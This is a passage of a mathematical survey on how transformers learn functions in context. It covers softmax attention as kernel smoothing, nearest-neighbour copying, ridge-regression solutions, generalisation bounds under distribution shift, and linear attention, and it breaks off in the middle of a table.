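The one-layer softmax model already interpolates. If all inputs have length one, the inner product of an example and the query equals 1 − ‖x_i − x_query‖²/2, so it depends only on the distance between them. With Q = cI, a multiple of the identity, the attention scores become

$$
a_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{c}{2}\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\tfrac{c}{2}\|x_j - x_{\text{query}}\|^2\right)} .
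$$

The prediction is an average of the labels, with weights that fall along a bell curve with distance from the query. Statisticians have known this method since 1964 as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The bell curve's width is 1/√c, which *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) describes as the square root of the softmax temperature. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) calls the region that receives most of the attention the attention window.

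Suppose the labels contain independent noise with variance σ². For given inputs, the expected squared error is then

$$
\Big(\sum_i a_i f(x_i) - f(x_{\text{query}})\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2 .
$$

The first term is the squared bias, which is large when a wide window averages out variation in the function. The second comes from the noise and is large when a narrow window averages too few labels.

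In this example, the function is f(x) = L|x| on a line, the query is at 0, the ten examples are at distances 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from it, and the noise variance is 0.25. The last three columns give the expected squared error for a constant function, a gentle slope and a steep slope.

| c | Window width | Score of nearest example | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unlimited | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 2.75 |
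| 10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| very large | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The plain average is best for the constant function, c = 10 for the gentle slope and c = 100 for the steep one. Putting all the weight on one example, which was the goal in the look-up setting, is never best here.

### How the training functions set the width

Collins and colleagues show that minimising the training loss selects a suitable window. Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and one of their two function classes consists of functions with a single bend:

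$$
f(x) = l_1 (u^\top x)_+ + l_2 (-u^\top x)_+ + b .
$$

Here (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, u is a random direction, and l₁, l₂ and b are uniform between −L and L. Every function in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

The main theorem states that every minimiser of the loss has the form Q = cI. For long enough prompts and noise that is neither tiny nor overwhelming, c satisfies the following bounds, up to constants that depend on d:

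$$
\Lambda^{1/(d+2)} \;\lesssim\; c \;\lesssim\; \Lambda^{2/(d+2)}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{N L^2}{\sigma^2} .
$$

The window should be narrower for steeper functions and longer prompts, and wider for noisier labels. For linear functions plus a constant, the exponents are 1/(d+4) and 2(d+2)/((d+1)(d+4)).

The bounds follow from the sizes of the two error terms, which Mokhtari (2024) outlines in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, a talk about the same paper. The squared bias is between order L²/c² and order L²/c. The noise term is of order σ²c^(d/2)/N, because a window of width 1/√c contains roughly N/c^(d/2) examples.

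Setting c = Λ^(2/(d+2)) makes both L²/c and the noise term equal to L²Λ^(−2/(d+2)), so the total error at the best c is at most of this order. The squared bias is at least L²/c², so the best c is at least of order Λ^(1/(d+2)). The noise term cannot exceed the total error, so the best c is at most of order Λ^(2/(d+2)).

In high dimensions, the bounds on c depend only weakly on how steep the functions are. Making the functions ten times as steep multiplies Λ by 100. In 5 dimensions, this multiplies the lower bound on c by 1.9 and the upper bound by 3.7. In 100 dimensions, the bounds rise by only 5% and 9%, because a window much narrower than the sphere would contain hardly any examples.

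The theorem describes the minimum of the loss but does not guarantee that training converges to it. In experiments with the Adam optimiser, Collins and colleagues found that Q grew faster over 2,000 training steps when L was larger, the noise was smaller or the prompt was longer. Each effect is in the direction the theorem implies, but the speed of growth is only indirect evidence of where the minimum lies.

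The window can also be wider in some directions than in others. Suppose all training functions are linear and depend only on the part of the input that lies in one k-dimensional subspace. With noiseless labels and a cap on the size of Q within that subspace, the best symmetric Q is a multiple of the projection onto it. The layer then measures distance only in directions that affect the labels, which reduces the effective dimension from d to k. In simulations with d = 10 and k = 2, softmax attention learned the subspace for linear, quadratic and cosine functions. But if a new function varies in one of the discarded directions, the layer averages over that direction completely.

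### Steeper and flatter test functions

A layer trained on the bent functions has an expected squared error of at most order L²/Λ^(1/(d+2)) on any function with Lipschitz constant L. The function can belong to a different class, as long as it is no steeper than the steepest training functions. This generality requires many examples, since halving the bound in 5 dimensions takes 128 times as many.

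If the test functions are the training functions multiplied by L′/L, the squared bias is multiplied by (L′/L)² and the noise term stays the same. Steeper test functions therefore cause a large error that a narrower window would have reduced. In the table above, a layer with c = 10 has an error of 0.78 on the steep function, compared with 0.30 for c = 100.

Collins and colleagues conclude that a similar Lipschitz constant is both sufficient and necessary for generalisation. "Necessary" is too strong for flatter functions, where the error falls. The layer with c = 100 has an error of 0.30 on the steep slope and 0.17 on the gentle one, though a layer with c = 10 reaches 0.07 on the gentle slope. The c = 100 layer's higher error there comes from leftover noise, which the theorem's lower bound for flatter functions describes. That bound should include a factor of σ², which the published statement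 omits.

Steepness (L) evidently mattered more than the type of function in experiments with 200 examples in 5 dimensions and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Layers trained on linear, bent or cosine functions with L = 1 did about equally well on each of the three classes. On cosine functions with L = 1, a layer trained on linear functions of the same steepness did far better than layers trained on cosines with L = 0.1 or L = 10.

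The poor result after training with L = 10 probably has a different cause from the one in the theorem. Noise this small adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error, whatever the window. With 200 examples in 5 dimensions, the nearest example is typically about 0.4 from the query, and cos(10u·x) can change sign over that distance. Neighbours' labels then carry little information about the query's label, so training may not have favoured a narrow window.

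If the new functions are known to be steeper, lowering the attention temperature can narrow the window without retraining. Linear attention, which has no softmax, has no window to adjust, because multiplying Q by a constant leaves the relative weights unchanged. Collins and colleagues prove that its error on the bent functions is at least order L², however long the prompt, because its prediction is a linear function of the query and can't reproduce the bend.

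### Copying the nearest label

As the noise becomes small relative to the steepness, the best window shrinks until it contains only the example nearest to the query. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can learn this nearest-neighbor rule. The training inputs are uniform on the sphere, and the labels are +1 or −1 and uncorrelated, like coin flips. The correct answer is defined as the label of the nearest example, so the prompts have no underlying smooth function.

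Because the labels are uncorrelated, the training loss takes a familiar form:

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1 - a_{\text{near}})^2 + \sum_{i \neq \text{near}} a_i^2\Big].
$$

This is the loss from the look-up setting, with the nearest example in place of the query's own feature. By symmetry, gradient descent changes only two numbers, the multiple c and a penalty p. The penalty is needed because the softmax includes the query's own column, which has a zero instead of a label. By the theorem, the loss converges to zero if p starts large enough and N is at least of order √d log d. Convergence is slow because c has to grow without limit but grows only logarithmically in the number of steps.

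The second theorem covers shifted data. The test inputs can have any distribution on the sphere and can depend on one another, and the labels can be any numbers between −R and R. The theorem requires a margin δ. If an example's label differs from the nearest example's, its squared distance from the query must be at least δ greater than the nearest example's.

In a prompt with margin δ, each example other than the nearest gets at most e^(−cδ/2) times the nearest one's score. There are fewer than N of these examples, and their labels differ from the nearest label by at most 2R. Once the query's own column gets no attention, the squared difference between the prediction and the nearest label is therefore at most 4R²N²e^(−cδ). Since c grows logarithmically with the number of training steps, this bound falls as a power of that number. Prompts without the margin can each add an error of order R².

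The proof sketch has a gap concerning the query's own column. If s is the inner product of the query and its nearest example, the nearest example outweighs that column only when p exceeds c(1 − s). Li, Cao and colleagues argue that it is enough for p − c to grow without limit. That is enough when the nearest example lies within 90 degrees of the query, but s can be as low as −1, and p must then be about 2c. In training, all N examples lie beyond 90 degrees with probability only 2^(−N), but shifted data could consist entirely of such prompts. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that p/c tends to 2 in a closely related model.

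Li, Cao and colleagues also trained the layer from random starting weights, with 16 to 64 examples per prompt in 8 or 16 dimensions. It still learned the rule, though more slowly for longer prompts and higher dimensions. The error on shifted data with a margin of 0.1 fell much faster than the training loss, because the margin excludes near-ties, and uniformly drawn training prompts include many of them.

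Both theorems measure the prediction's distance from the label of the nearest example rather than from the value of a target function at the query. To bound the error relative to a target function f, one must add the difference between f at the nearest example and f at the query. This difference is zero if f is constant between the two points, as a classification rule is away from its boundaries. Copying a single label also carries all of its noise into the prediction.

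A majority vote among the k nearest examples would reduce the effect of noise. Wu and Cao prove that a single pass through one attention layer can't compute this vote for odd k from 3 to N − 2, even when the distances are well separated. The layer can compute it in k steps, each time adding one neighbour's label to a running total and recording which neighbour it used. The record lowers that neighbour's score, so the layer selects the next nearest one in the following step. Gradient descent can find the weights for this procedure by training on the first step alone.

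A guarantee can also cover only part of a class of functions, even when every function in the class is locally constant. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (Le, Lok and colleagues, 2026) studies functions that equal 1 up to an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 beyond it. An attention head estimates the threshold as a weighted average of the example inputs, where an input x with label y gets a weight proportional to exp(λy + μx). When λ and μ are large and well balanced, nearly all the weight goes to the largest input with label 1, which is typically about 1/N below the threshold. In an idealised version of training with unlimited data, μ grows as the fourth root of training time.

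These weights depend on the labels, so the head may fail on new thresholds. If the training thresholds range from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio λ/μ tends to 0.9. For a new threshold of 0.05, the best example with label 1 has an exponent of about 0.95μ, while an example near 1 with label 0 has an exponent of about μ. The second exponent is larger, so the head eventually returns almost 1 instead of 0.05. A new threshold of 0.95 does not cause this problem, although it is equally far outside the training range.

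### Inferring the rest from basis functions

All the predictions of function values so far are averages or votes, so they can't go beyond the labels in the prompt. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, remove this limit. Their target functions are combinations of m basis functions,

$$
f(v) = \theta_1 \varphi_1(v) + \dots + \theta_m \varphi_m(v),
$$

where the basis functions φ are the same in every prompt and the coefficients θ change. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions* (2023) had already constructed transformers by hand for such problems. Yang and colleagues prove that training can find a solution.

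There is a fixed list of K inputs. Every prompt gives noisy labels for the first N of them, and the model has to predict the labels of all K. Its single layer has H attention heads, each with its own matrix Q_h, and the prediction for input v_k is

$$
\hat y_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{h,k}\, a_i^{(h)}(v_k),
$$

where a_i^(h)(v_k) is head h's attention score for example i. The numbers w_{h,k} are trained too, and they can be negative. With a single head, all examples would have weights of the same sign. Several heads can produce any combination of signs.

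The training coefficients are independent with mean zero and variance one. Under suitable step sizes, the distance of the loss from its minimum after t steps satisfies

$$
L(t) - L_{\min} \le \left(1 - \frac{\eta\,\zeta}{2K}\right)^{t} \left(L(0) - L_{\min}\right).
$$

Here η is the step size for the w's, and ζ measures how varied the heads' initial attention patterns are. With at least N heads and random initial matrices, ζ is positive under a mild condition on the inputs. The excess loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, so making it ten times smaller takes a fixed number of extra steps. In the look-up setting, the same reduction eventually took ten times as many steps. The rates differ because finite weights can reach the minimum here, while attention in the look-up setting concentrates fully only as Q grows without bound.

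At the minimum, the model's predictions for the unlabelled inputs are those of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients. It chooses the θ that minimises

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(y_i - \theta^\top \varphi(v_i)\right)^2 + m\tau\, \|\theta\|^2,
$$

where τ is the noise level, and then evaluates the fitted function at the new inputs. The trained model comes within any chosen accuracy of this prediction for every coefficient vector of bounded length, whether or not training could have produced it. The reason is the same as for look-up: the weights on the labels don't depend on the labels.

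The prompt 1 → 5, 2 → 7, 4 → 11 from the start shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose the basis functions are 1 and x, and the query is 6. Without noise, the regression gives the three labels the weights −5/7, 1/14 and 23/14, and correctly predicts 15. A softmax average cannot exceed 11, the largest label. The same regression weights work for any straight line, because only the labels change from one line to another. For f(x) = 7 − 3x, the labels are 4, 1 and −5, and the weights give the correct prediction of −11.

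If the prompt has fewer examples than basis functions, the labels do not determine the coefficients. Given only 1 → 5, ridge regression with a very small penalty gives the shortest coefficient vector that fits, (2.5, 2.5), and predicts 17.5 for an input of 6. For the other function, it predicts 14 instead of −11. Convergence to ridge regression therefore does not guarantee a small error on the target function.

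The model's trained weights minimise the average squared error over the training functions among all fixed weightings of the labels. Yang and colleagues also argue that the model predicts best when N is close to m, because its penalty then matches that of another ridge estimator, which they treat as the best possible. But that estimator is itself a fixed weighting of the labels, so its average error over the training functions can't be lower than the model's. Their experiment with m = 100 measures the distance between the two estimators, not the error of either.

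Other experiments used 30 labelled inputs out of 200 and 20 basis functions. With fewer than 30 heads, the one-layer model's loss stopped far above its minimum, and with 400 heads training became unstable. A test with coefficients of mean 1 and variance 4 gave a higher loss than the training distribution but the same downward trend. These coefficient vectors have five times the average squared length of those in training, so a higher loss is expected even if the model has learned the right weights.

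The theorem applies only when every prompt labels the same N inputs. The model learns a separate list of N weights for each of the K inputs, so it generalises to new functions and to inputs that the prompt does not label. The theorem does not cover inputs outside those K.

### What the unseen function has to share

The table gives the expected squared error of each of the three rules on one prompt, with examples at 1, 2 and 4 and a query at 3.5. The local average uses a window of width 1, and the basis functions are 1 and x.

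| Target function | Local average | Nearest label | Straight-line basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, noise variance 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0 below 3 and 10 above, no noise | 8.7 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 2x + 3, no noise | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule works best on the kind of function it assumes. The local average requires the new function to be about as smooth as the training functions, with similar noise. This is the weakest requirement, but the local average also improves most slowly as the prompt gets longer. Copying the nearest label requires the function to be constant between the query and that example, but the size and pattern of its values can be arbitrary. The basis method requires the new function to be a combination of the same basis functions. It can then recover the function exactly from as few as m noiseless examples, including values outside the range of the labels.

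None of these three layers can switch rules after seeing the labels, because training fixes the weights for given inputs. Larger models are more flexible. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a large transformer pretrained on functions of varying smoothness can adapt to the smoothness of a new one. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers can fit a polynomial within a local window, which combines a smoothness assumption with a basis.

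## Statistical bounds on the error for new functions

Ma and colleagues' result on functions of varying smoothness applies to any network that minimises the loss on a large set of training prompts, whether it is found by gradient descent or some other method. Many statistical bounds on in-context learning have this form. They cover deep networks and broad classes of functions, which proofs about gradient descent rarely do, but they assume that training succeeds.

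### Existence, learnability and training

An existence theorem shows only that some choice of weights works. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) constructs one transformer that predicts every function in a broad class from noisy examples. Its weights depend on the class but not on the individual function.

The network first computes m fixed features of each input. Each feature is roughly a step that rises from 0 to 1 as the input crosses some plane. Every function in the class is close to a weighted sum of these features, and the absolute values of the weights have a small total. The layers then estimate the weights from the prompt by running an algorithm for the Lasso, a form of least squares that penalises this total. With constants and logarithms left out, D layers and N examples give a squared error of at most order

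$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{m}{D} + \frac{\log M}{m},
$$

where M is the number of representative pairs of function and input that it takes to approximate all the others. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, twice as many features and four times as many layers.

The bound holds for each function separately, but nobody trained this network. Its attention layers even use a logistic function instead of the softmax.

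Even though a good network exists, training could return one like model B in the early example, which has the same training loss but fails on slopes outside the training range.

A learnability theorem bounds the error of every network in a given class that has the lowest, or nearly the lowest, loss on the training prompts. It therefore guarantees only what all these networks share, a low average error on new functions from the training distribution. Guarantees for gradient descent, like the one for a single attention layer, give more information about which solution training reaches, but they apply to much simpler networks.

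### Four sources of error

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, prove a learnability theorem that keeps the sources of error apart. Training uses Γ independently drawn functions, with one prompt of N noisy examples for each. If a network in their class comes within ε_opt of the lowest possible loss on these prompts, its expected squared error on a new draw is at most of order

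$$
R_N + N^{-A} + \frac{H + 1}{\Gamma} + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} .
$$

- R_N comes from the finite prompt, because N noisy examples leave the function partly undetermined.
- N^(−A) comes from the limits of the architecture. The exponent A can be as large as one likes, at the cost of a larger network.
- (H + 1)/Γ comes from the finite number of training functions. H measures how many distinct predictors the class contains, and it grows at most like a power of N times log Γ.
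- ε_opt comes from imperfect optimisation.

The theorem assumes a value for ε_opt and does not show that any algorithm achieves it. The convergence guarantees for one attention layer don't show this either, because they concern a different network and the expected loss rather than the loss on Γ prompts.

Seo and Kim's inputs lie near several smooth surfaces of different dimensions, such as a curve and a sphere. Surface k has dimension d_k and holds a share p_k of the inputs, and the target function has smoothness α_k on it (roughly, the number of derivatives it has). The prompt term is then

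$$
R_N = \sum_k p_k\, (N p_k)^{-2\alpha_k/(2\alpha_k + d_k)} .
$$

With a single surface of dimension d, this is N^(−2α/(2α+d)), the classical rate for estimating a smooth function from N noisy values.

Suppose 90% of the inputs lie on a curve and 10% on a two-dimensional surface, with smoothness 1 on both. With 1,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the squared error is about 0.011 on the curve and 0.1 on the surface. The average error is about 0.02, and half of it comes from the surface, although only 10% of queries fall there.

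No method can beat R_N by more than a constant factor for every distribution of functions, however many functions it trains on. A particular distribution may be far easier. For example, if every function is zero, a network that always predicts zero has no error.

### Functions that share structure

The prompt term R_N treats each new function as a separate estimation problem. If the training functions form a small family, the model only needs the prompt to identify which member produced the labels. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this idea.

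A family of functions has dimension d_f if about r^(−d_f) representative functions are enough to put every member within distance r of one of them. The inputs have dimension d_x, defined the same way. Moving an input a distance s changes a function's value by at most a constant times s^α, where α is at most 1. The labels have no noise.

The proof constructs a three-block transformer that stores representative functions in its weights. The network compares the prompt's labels with each stored function, gives most weight to the closest ones and averages their values at the query. Attention again concentrates on a match, this time a stored function instead of an example in the prompt.

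For a network that exactly minimises the loss on Γ training prompts, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

$$
\epsilon^2 + \frac{(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon})^3}{\epsilon^{4} N} + \frac{N^2 (\log \tfrac{N}{\epsilon})^{d_x/\alpha + 1}}{\epsilon^{q}\, \Gamma}, \qquad q = d_f + \frac{3 d_x}{\alpha} .
$$

Here ε sets how finely the stored functions cover the family. A smaller ε reduces the first term but makes it harder to pick the right stored function from N examples (the second term) and to learn the network from Γ prompts (the third). With the best ε, the bound becomes

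$$
\max\left\{ \left(\frac{(\log N)^3}{N}\right)^{1/3},\ \left(\frac{N^2 (\log N)^{d_x/\alpha+1}}{\Gamma}\right)^{2/(q+2)} \right\}.
$$

For a two-dimensional family on a one-dimensional input with α = 1, q is 5. Leaving out constants and logarithms gives these values:

| Examples N | Training functions Γ | Prompt term | Training term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.10 | 1.00 |
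| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With a million training functions, the training term dominates, and lengthening the prompt from 100 to 1,000 examples makes the bound worse. The factor N² reflects the size of the constructed network, which grows with the prompt. Actual predictions needn't get worse, since a network could ignore the extra examples. At 1,000 examples, the prompt term dominates only above about 3 billion training functions.

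These figures compare the terms and don't predict errors. Restoring the logarithm alone raises the prompt term at 1,000 examples from 0.10 to 0.69.

Once Γ is large enough, the error falls like N^(−1/3) in any dimension. Shi and colleagues contrast this with the classical exponent 2α/(2α + d_x), which shrinks as the dimension grows. But the classical exponent is larger than 1/3 whenever d_x is below 4α. In the example above it is 2/3, so the theorem guarantees a slower rate than that of a method that ignores the shared structure.

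The experiment by Shi and colleagues is better evidence that shared structure helps. They trained one transformer on all quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional subfamily. They tested both transformers on functions from the subfamily and compared them with a ridge regression that fitted all 21 coefficients to each prompt. The table entries are mean squared errors.

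| Examples | Trained on the subfamily | Trained on all quadratics | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

If the labels have no noise, as in the theory, two examples are usually enough to identify a function in a known two-dimensional linear family. The error of 0.016 that remains after 20 examples would then come from imperfect learning of the family, not from a lack of information in the prompt.

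### The Bayes predictor as the target

Another way to split the error is to compare the network with the Bayes predictor, which does exact Bayesian inference with the training distribution as its prior. No predictor has a lower average squared error on that distribution. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the fact that a network's average error equals the Bayes predictor's error, which training cannot reduce, plus the Bayes gap, which is the mean squared distance between the network's predictions and the Bayes predictor's.

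They bound the gap for a network that averages m learned features of the examples with equal weights and passes the result, together with the query, to a second network. With logarithms left out, a network that minimises the training loss has a gap of at most order

$$
m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{N\Gamma} + \frac{1}{\Gamma},
$$

where d is the input dimension plus one and α is a smoothness exponent. Longer prompts help here, because the network makes a prediction after every example and each training prompt therefore supplies N prediction problems. The contrast with the factor N² in the previous bound shows how strongly such rates depend on the architecture.

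The training distribution may mix several types of function, such as linear functions and combinations of basis functions. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes predictor's uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate, so the remaining error soon depends only on how hard the true type is to learn. In their analysis, input shift adds a penalty to the Bayes gap proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move the inputs to turn one distribution into the other.

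### Test functions from a different distribution

Ma and colleagues also take the Bayes predictor as the target, but they let the distribution of functions change. Let π be the training distribution, μ the test distribution, g the Bayes predictor for π, and Δ the mean squared distance between the network and g under π. If all function values lie between −R and R, the network's average squared error under μ is at most

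$$
4R\sqrt{\left(\chi^2(\mu,\pi) + 1\right)\Delta} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(g - f)^2\right], \qquad \chi^2(\mu,\pi) = \sum_f \frac{\mu(f)^2}{\pi(f)} - 1 .
$$

The sum defines the chi-squared distance for a finite list of functions, and an integral replaces it for continuous families. Two functions are enough to show how it behaves:

| Training shares of f₁ and f₂ | Test shares | Chi-squared distance |
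| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 9 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0 and 1 | 999 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | infinite |

In the third row, let z be the network's mean squared distance from the Bayes predictor on prompts from f₂. These prompts contribute 0.1z to Δ, so z is at most 10Δ. In the fourth row, the bound is 1,000Δ. In the last row, f₂ lies outside the training support and contributes nothing to Δ, so z can take any value that the range of the predictions allows. An infinite distance is correct there because the training loss contains no information about f₂.

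For general distributions, the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces the square root and makes the bound loose. With R = 1, Δ = 0.0001 and a chi-squared distance of 9, the first term is 0.13, although the direct argument limits z to 0.001. In exchange, the bound allows some functions to be arbitrarily many times more common in testing than in training.

The second term depends only on the Bayes predictor. In the main theorem, the training functions take d-dimensional inputs and have several levels of smoothness, while the test functions all have smoothness β. Ma and colleagues prove that the Bayes predictor's squared error on each function with smoothness β is at most of order N^(−2β/(2β+d)), even though the predictor is not given β in advance.

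A large enough transformer that minimises the loss on enough training prompts achieves the same rate simultaneously for all test distributions within a chosen chi-squared distance of the training functions with smoothness β. The theorem does not specify how large the transformer must be or how many prompts it needs, but both should grow with the permitted distance.

Even a method given the test distribution can't improve this rate, provided that no function's probability in testing exceeds its probability in training by more than a fixed factor. This lower bound applies to each such test distribution, whereas Seo and Kim's applies only to the hardest one.

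Ma and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on about 115 million prompts. In the main tests, each prompt had 30 examples in five dimensions, and each function varied along a single direction. To create a distribution shift, they drew some coefficients of the test functions from between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1. The errors stayed close to those without the shift, and smoother functions gave lower errors in both cases.

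Halving a coefficient's range doubles χ² + 1, so halving the ranges of ten coefficients multiplies it by 1,024 and the first term of the bound by 32. The experiment suggests that this increase is too pessimistic for such a mild shift. Extending the range to [0, 2] would make the distance infinite, because coefficients above 1 never occur in training.

### Heavy-tailed training distributions

Including unusual functions in training can help prepare a model for them at test time. A heavy-tailed distribution supplies them because it produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. Azizian and Hasan prove that heavy tails help the Bayes predictor recognise unusual functions but make it harder to learn that predictor from few training functions.

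Their first result concerns a fixed target function with parameters θ. As the prompt grows, the Bayes predictor's weights concentrate on functions that produce nearly the same data as θ. The leading term in the bound on the remaining discrepancy is proportional to

$$
\frac{1}{N} \log \frac{1}{\pi(\theta)},
$$

where π(θ) is now the density of the training distribution at θ. The table gives the logarithm for one parameter and two training distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. One is normal, and the other is a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

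| Parameter θ | Normal | Heavy-tailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The normal distribution is slightly better for ordinary functions, but at θ = 10 it needs about five times as many examples to reduce the leading term to the same size. If the density at θ is zero, the discrepancy may not shrink to zero, no matter how long the prompt is.

The second result bounds the gap between the loss on the training prompts and the expected loss. The gap shrinks like 1/√Γ, but extreme functions make the training loss unreliable. For small enough δ, a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ contains a factor δ^(−1/q), where q is the largest whole number for which the qth power of the parameters has a finite average. For δ = 0.0001, this factor is 100 if the parameters follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and 2.8 if they follow one with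 10.

Azizian and Hasan tested both predictions on linear functions, with prompts of up to 64 examples. When every training step used a new function, lighter-tailed distributions gave lower errors for small shifts in the weights, and heavier-tailed ones gave lower errors for large shifts. With few training functions, the advantage of heavy tails under large shifts disappeared. The pattern found with a new function at every step also appeared when the model had to predict the next value of a random process that drifts back toward a mean.

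Every training distribution in these tests has positive density everywhere, so the results apply to functions that are rare in training but not to functions that the distribution excludes.

### What the bounds say about one function

The theorems differ in the predictor they describe and in the functions they cover.

| Result | Predictor | Functions covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Jiao and colleagues | A constructed network | Every function in the class |
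| Shi and colleagues, construction | A constructed network | Every function in the family |
| Ma and colleagues, first step | The Bayes predictor | Every function with smoothness β |
| Azizian and Hasan, fixed target | The Bayes predictor | Every function with positive density |
| Seo and Kim; Shi and colleagues, learnability | A network with low training loss | The average over training functions |
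| Wakayama and Suzuki | A network with low training loss | The average over training functions |
| Ma and colleagues, main theorem | A network with low training loss | Averages at a finite chi-squared distance |

The guarantees for individual functions all concern predictors that did not come from training. For a network chosen by its training loss, the guarantees bound only the average error across functions, so they don't identify the functions with unusually large errors.

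If training draws functions from a finite list, the error on a function with share p of the draws is at most the average error divided by p. In a continuous family, every individual function has share zero. A test distribution that always returns the same function is therefore infinitely far from the training distribution in chi-squared distance, even when that function lies in the middle of the support. As a result, Ma and colleagues' main theorem does not bound a trained network's error on that function.

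The theorem limits the average error over a neighbourhood of the function. If the functions in the neighbourhood make up 1% of the training distribution, their average error is at most 100 times the overall average. Bounding the error on the function itself would also require showing that the network's error changes slowly between similar functions, and none of these theorems establishes that. The one-layer model avoids the problem because its attention scores don't depend on the labels, so the norm bound applies to every linear function.

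## Linear attention: estimating a function's weights from the prompt

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so each label's weight is an inner product, which can be negative, and the weights need not add up to one. The weights still don't depend on the labels, so the error on any single linear function has an exact formula. Zhang and colleagues derived this formula for the solution that training reaches.

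A linear attention layer estimates the function's weight vector from all the examples and applies it to the query, rather than looking for a matching example. Suppose the function is f(x) = 3x and the inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the labels are −6, −3, 3 and 6. Multiplying each input by its label and averaging gives 7.5. Dividing that by the average squared input, 2.5, gives the slope, 3. For the query 6, the prediction is therefore 18, whereas a softmax average of the labels could never exceed the largest label, 6.

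Least squares calculates the divisor, 2.5, from the prompt. A single layer of linear attention can't do this, so it divides by a fixed number learned in training. This doesn't harm its predictions when the function changes, but it does when the scale of the inputs changes.

### Where training ends up

Zhang and colleagues draw the inputs from a d-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ, and the weight vectors from a standard normal distribution. The labels have no noise. Training prompts have N examples and test prompts have M. The trained layer predicts

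$$
\hat y_{\text{query}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right), \qquad A = vU,
$$

where the number v comes from the value matrix and U is the block of the merged key and query matrix that acts on inputs.

The loss is not convex, because reversing the signs of both v and U leaves the predictions unchanged, but the midpoint between the two solutions is zero, where the layer always predicts zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, still reaches a global minimum if v and U start small and suitably balanced. Their central step is to show that the squared gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss, so training can't stall. The entries that would let labels influence the attention weights start at zero and stay there.

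The theorem also identifies the minimum that training reaches:

$$
A = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\, I .
$$

Here tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. To see where Γ comes from, let S be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over a training prompt. The average product of input and label is then Sw, so the prediction is x_queryᵀASw. In a very long prompt, S is close to Λ, and A = Λ⁻¹ would recover w. In a shorter prompt, S fluctuates, and the expected squared error is smallest when A times the mean of S² equals the mean of S. For normal inputs these means are ΓΛ and Λ, which gives A = Γ⁻¹. The extra terms in Γ shrink the estimate, which limits the error caused by the fluctuations.

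### The error on one function

With 10 dimensions, training prompts of 50 examples and identity covariance, Γ is 1 + 1/50 + 10/50 = 61/50 times the identity. The layer therefore multiplies every function by 50/61, or about 0.82. This shrinkage causes a squared error of (11/61)², or about 3.3%, of the function's variance, and a longer test prompt can't remove it.

A finite test prompt adds a second error. For identity covariance, Zhang and colleagues' formula becomes

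$$
\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat y_{\text{query}} - f(x_{\text{query}}))^2\right]}{\|w\|^2} = \left(\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{N}{N+d+1}\right)^2 \frac{d+1}{M}.
$$

The table gives this relative error for d = 10.

| Examples in the test prompt | Trained on 50 examples | Trained on 500 examples | Least squares |
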